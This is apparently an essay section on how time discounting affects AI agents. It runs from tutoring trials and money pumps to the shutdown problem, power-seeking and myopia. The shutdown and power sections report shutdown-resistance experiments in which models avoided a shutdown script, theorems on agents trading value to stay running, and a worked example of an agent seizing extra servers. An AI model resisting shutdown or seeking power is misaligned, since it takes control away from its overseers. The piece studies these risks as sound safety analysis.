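| Trial | People analysed | Solved, AI group | Solved, control | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

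The first trial probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three practice problems, but weak participants in the AI group could pass this test by copying answers. The second trial used a pretest without AI instead, and the gap in solved problems was 6 percentage points, down from 17 in the first. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant, so the evidence for weaker unaided performance is better than the evidence for lower persistence.

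In the second trial, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. They later solved 65% of the problems and skipped 13%. Those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76% and skipped 5%, about the same as the control group. People chose how to use the assistant, so this doesn't prove that hints are harmless, although the groups had performed similarly on the pretest.

Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after 10 to 15 minutes of practice, so the effect may not last. However, *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a similar result from a trial by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students. Access to GPT-4 raised their performance by 48% in maths practice but lowered their scores by 17% in a later exam without AI.

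Whether an assistant should give a hint instead of an answer depends on the user's goals. Suppose a hint takes the user ten extra minutes today but saves them one minute on each of the next 30 days. Without discounting, the hint saves a net 20 minutes. With a δ of 0.9 per day, the later savings are worth only 8.6 minutes today, so the user is better off with the answer. A student preparing for an exam would probably endorse the undiscounted calculation, but someone who will never need fractions again saves no time later. The participants' pay didn't depend on their answers, and many may not have cared about getting better at fractions. The trials show that help can have delayed drawbacks, but not that these users would have wanted the assistant to hold back.

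### Paying to switch and switch back

An agent should arguably use its discount rate consistently, whatever that rate is. If its preferences reverse, it may pay for a trade and then pay again to undo it.

Suppose an agent that discounts hyperbolically, with k = 0.05 per day, is due to receive $100 in 60 days. A trader offers it $120 in 70 days in exchange for the $100 and a fee of $1 today. The agent values the $100 at $25 and the $120 at $26.67, so it accepts. On day 60, the $120 is ten days away and is worth $80 to the agent. The trader offers $85 in cash for it, and the agent accepts again. The agent now has $85 instead of $100 and has paid the $1 fee, while the trader has made $16.

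An exponential agent with a constant δ can't lose money this way, because it never changes its ranking of the two payments. This is an argument for consistency but not for patience, since an agent with a δ of 0.5 per day is extremely impatient but still consistent.

A sophisticated agent, which predicts its own reversals, can also avoid the trap. It knows that if it buys the $120 today, it will sell it for $85 on day 60. That $85 is worth only $21.25 to it today, so it keeps the $100. It avoids the loss but still doesn't get the $120, which it prefers today. It would therefore pay up to $1.67 for a version of the $120 that it cannot sell later.

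It is easy to bind a software agent's later choices. The firm could add a rule that blocks the invoice agent from settling for less than $110. As Strotz warned, such a rule also stops the agent from responding sensibly to news, for example that the customer is about to go bankrupt. If the agent could set a rule that the firm couldn't remove, the rule would also limit the firm's control over the agent. It is safer for the firm to set the rule and keep the power to change it.

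Foresight doesn't help if the agent can't predict what will change its choice. When no time horizon was stated, Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to choose whichever payment was listed second. A trader might get such an agent to buy and then sell the same payment by changing the order of the options. Effects like this are probably easier to exploit than true preference reversals, for which there is little evidence in language models.

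### Patience and shutdown

A patient agent gives more weight to later results, which it may not achieve if someone shuts it down first. *The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves that an agent willing to accept less now for more later will, in some cases, also accept less now to prevent or cause its own shutdown. A more patient agent will give up more to do so.

Thornley's example is an agent that tries to discover facts. Suppose it would rather find 101 facts in the second step than 50 in the first, and that it doesn't mind whether it shuts down immediately or after a step in which it finds nothing. Its preferences then combine as follows:

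1. It prefers 0 facts followed by 101 to 50 facts followed by 0.
2. It considers 50 facts followed by 0 just as good as 50 facts followed by immediate shutdown.
3. It therefore prefers 0 facts followed by 101 to 50 facts followed by immediate shutdown.

If the agent discounts exponentially, it will give up 50 facts now to keep running and find 101 one step later whenever 101 × δ is more than 50, which requires a discount factor δ above 0.495 per step. With a δ of 0.6 it would give up as many as 60 facts, and with a δ of 0.9 as many as 90.

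The theorem makes four assumptions about the agent's preferences:

- Its preference between two options doesn't depend on which other options are available.
- If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- It can compare any two outcomes, so it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent.
- It judges outcomes only by how well it achieves its goals at each step and by when it shuts down.

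These assumptions don't imply that every agent wants to keep running. An agent that prefers shutdown would give up something to bring it about. The theorem concerns what an agent would be willing to give up, not whether it can affect the decision. Thornley considers training impatient agents as a solution, but notes that impatience makes them less useful. Such training would work only if interfering with shutdown always required a greater sacrifice than the agent was willing to make.

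*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) questions whether theorems like this show that an agent about to cause a catastrophe would be hard to shut down. It mainly targets another of Thornley's theorems, which concludes that agents that prefer to keep running will try to prevent shutdown. That theorem assumes that an agent doesn't intrinsically care whether it interferes with the shutdown button. Thorstad compares the agent to a dog that wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. A request can change what an agent prefers, either because the agent cares about respecting people's wishes or because the request is evidence of danger.

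For example, suppose a shutdown request convinces the fact-finding agent that there is a 10% chance of a disaster as bad as losing 1,000 facts. Continuing is then worth

0.9 × 101 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −9.1

facts, so even a perfectly patient agent should shut down.

Thorstad does not discuss the theorem about patience, but the objection partly applies to it. If an agent counts disobeying a shutdown request as a failure to achieve its goals, keeping itself running may no longer be worthwhile. Patience still matters, because a more patient agent gives a large later gain more weight against that failure. The disagreement is mostly about how much training can make agents care about shutdown requests. Thornley doubts that we could be confident that training had made an agent care enough, because the agent might learn to avoid only the kinds of interference that it met in training. Thorstad replies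 that an agent that is not perfectly obedient would not necessarily ignore an emphatic warning of catastrophe.

Some experiments have tested how models respond to shutdown, but they don't isolate patience. In a study Thorstad discusses, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues told models, partway through a set of maths problems, that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. Three models from 2025 (OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When researchers at Google DeepMind explained to three leading models how to comply, the resistance disappeared. Unclear instructions therefore seem to explain most of this behaviour better than concern about later outcomes does.

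Another approach keeps the agent patient but makes it neutral about how long it runs. Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents to choose at random between a shorter and a longer game, and to collect as many coins as possible in whichever game they chose. Such an agent violates the assumption that it can compare any two outcomes. Thorstad objects that the agent gives up too much. If the short game offers one coin and the long one 100, an ordinary agent collects 100, while the neutral agent averages about 50. But the method is meant to stop agents from extending their own runs, and the loss would matter less if a person could decide when a longer run was worthwhile.

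### Patience and power

Power often takes time to pay off, so a patient agent has more reason to acquire it. For example, suppose that taking control of some extra servers costs an agent 10 units now and brings in 1 unit per step from the third step onwards. If it discounts exponentially, the servers are worth

δ³ / (1 − δ)

which is 7.3 units at a δ of 0.9 and 17.1 at 0.95. Only the more patient agent would take them.

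The best-known theorem about power-seeking applies to patient and impatient agents alike, for every δ from 0 up to, but not including, 1. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that keeping options open tends to be the best policy under most ways of assigning rewards to situations. Suppose an agent can end up in one of three states, one of which is shutdown. If the rewards 1, 2 and 3 can go to these states in any order, shutdown gets the highest reward in only two of the six orders. Turner and colleagues also conjectured that agents with a δ close to 1 tend to accumulate resources at others' expense.

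A 2023 theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar requires a high discount factor δ. They started with an agent that is in an unfamiliar situation and has learned a reward function that makes shutdown the best choice. They swapped the rewards for shutdown and for a state that the agent can keep returning to. After the swap, shutdown is no longer the best choice if δ is high enough. When there are many such states and the agent is equally likely to have learned any of these reward functions, it will probably avoid shutdown.

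In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) objects to this kind of counting. Designers don't choose rewards at random, and most possible rewards might favour immoral acts without making a moral agent likely to commit them. Thorstad also imagines replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. By the same counting argument, most agents would choose to count sheep. Either this change easily solves the problem, or the number of states is weak evidence of what an agent will do.

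Thorstad adds that keeping options open is very different from seeking enough power to disempower humanity. An agent capable of disempowering humanity might also understand the reasons not to. These objections weaken the link between the theorems and catastrophe, but they don't affect the server example. If an agent's goals make power useful and it has no competing concerns, a higher δ gives it more reason to acquire power.

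The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in the essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* that an agent will seek power as a means to its goals only if it cares about consequences over a long enough period to gain the power and then use it. An agent that has to finish a coding task in ten minutes may have no time to benefit from breaking into other computers. An agent that can gain and use power more quickly could be dangerous with a shorter time horizon.

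Carlsmith thinks many useful tasks don't need a long horizon and sees no strong commercial case for an unlimited one. But helping a company grow over five years or managing a retirement portfolio requires looking further ahead. Training could also produce a long horizon by accident, for instance if an agent learns that being harmless includes preventing harm in the distant future.

Caring about the future isn't enough, because seeking power must also look better to the agent than its best legitimate option. Carlsmith notes that this depends on what the agent expects to lose if it fails. Patience can therefore also discourage misconduct. Suppose an agent could gain 5 units now by breaking a rule, with a 50% chance of losing access to work that brings it 1 unit in every later step. The expected loss is

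0.5 × δ / (1 − δ)

or 2 units at a δ of 0.8 and 9.5 at 0.95. The impatient agent breaks the rule, while the patient one obeys it to protect its future work.

### Making agents short-sighted on purpose

Some researchers have proposed discouraging deception by making agents myopic, so that they care only about the present step or episode. Deception often means giving up something now to gain more later, and an agent that puts no weight on the future would have no reason to do this.

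*Open Problems with Myopia* describes a button that gives an agent +1 in the current episode and −10 in the next. The designers want the agent to press it, because refusing means giving up reward now for the sake of later reward, as a deceptive agent would. An agent that discounts exponentially presses the button only if its discount factor δ is below 0.1 per episode, so moderate impatience isn't enough to make it press.

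Some papers write "discount rate" when they mean the discount factor, δ. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes its short-sighted agents as having a "time discount rate of zero", meaning a δ of zero. An actual discount rate of zero would make δ equal to 1 and the agent perfectly patient. Thorstad also uses the term this way, so a "discount rate" close to 1 there means that the agent is patient.

Even an agent with a δ of zero might refuse to press the button, for several reasons:

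- **Similar agents:** The agent may expect the agents in other episodes to reason as it does. If they all press the button, each gets 1 − 10 = −9, and if they all refuse, each gets 0. If it treats its own choice as a sign of what its predecessor did, it will refuse.
- **Uncertainty about the date:** Suppose the −10 instead falls on every agent after step 1,000. An agent that thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is already past that step should refuse for its own immediate benefit. Similarly, an agent might behave deceptively because it doesn't know whether it is in training or in real use.
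- **Concern about its own existence:** An agent may suspect that an earlier version is simulating it to decide whether it should exist. It might then accept a cost to benefit that earlier version.
- **The wrong goal:** An agent could care only about the present and have the goal of not pressing the button. Short-sightedness limits when outcomes matter to an agent, but not which outcomes it wants.

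The first three problems arise from particular ways of reasoning about decisions, and *Open Problems with Myopia* has no experiments showing how often real agents reason this way. It suggests designing agents that don't, but a capable agent might change its own reasoning if this restriction made it less successful. A short-sighted agent may also have an immediate reason to manipulate whoever approves its actions. And short-sighted training, such as MONA, may not produce a short-sighted agent.

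A less extreme option is a deadline. The forum post *Can time preferences make AI safe?* describes a question-answering system that gives no value to anything after a fixed date, so it has no reason to attempt a deception that would pay off only later. The post suggests measuring time with a tamper-proof clock, perhaps based on radioactive decay. A deadline would not prevent schemes that pay off before it, and a more capable system could complete more of them in the same time.

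Short-sightedness can also make an agent useless. Thornley points out that a step may be as short as a single action, so an agent that cares only about the next step would seem to flail. The invoice agent would never read the customer's correspondence, because reading brings no reward until the agent sends a good reply. If the horizon covers the whole dispute, the agent can read, ask questions and wait ten days for the $120, but it still has no reason to protect a customer relationship whose benefits come next year.

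An agent with a short horizon can still give patient advice. It can recommend a payment that arrives in four years because that is the best answer to the user's question today, without having any goal for what happens to the money afterwards. An agent whose goal is to make sure the user is better off in four years has a reason to keep running until then. A short-horizon agent can therefore be enough when the user only needs advice. It is harder to use one to run the produce wholesaler for a quarter, because that job requires repeatedly choosing actions based on their effects weeks later.
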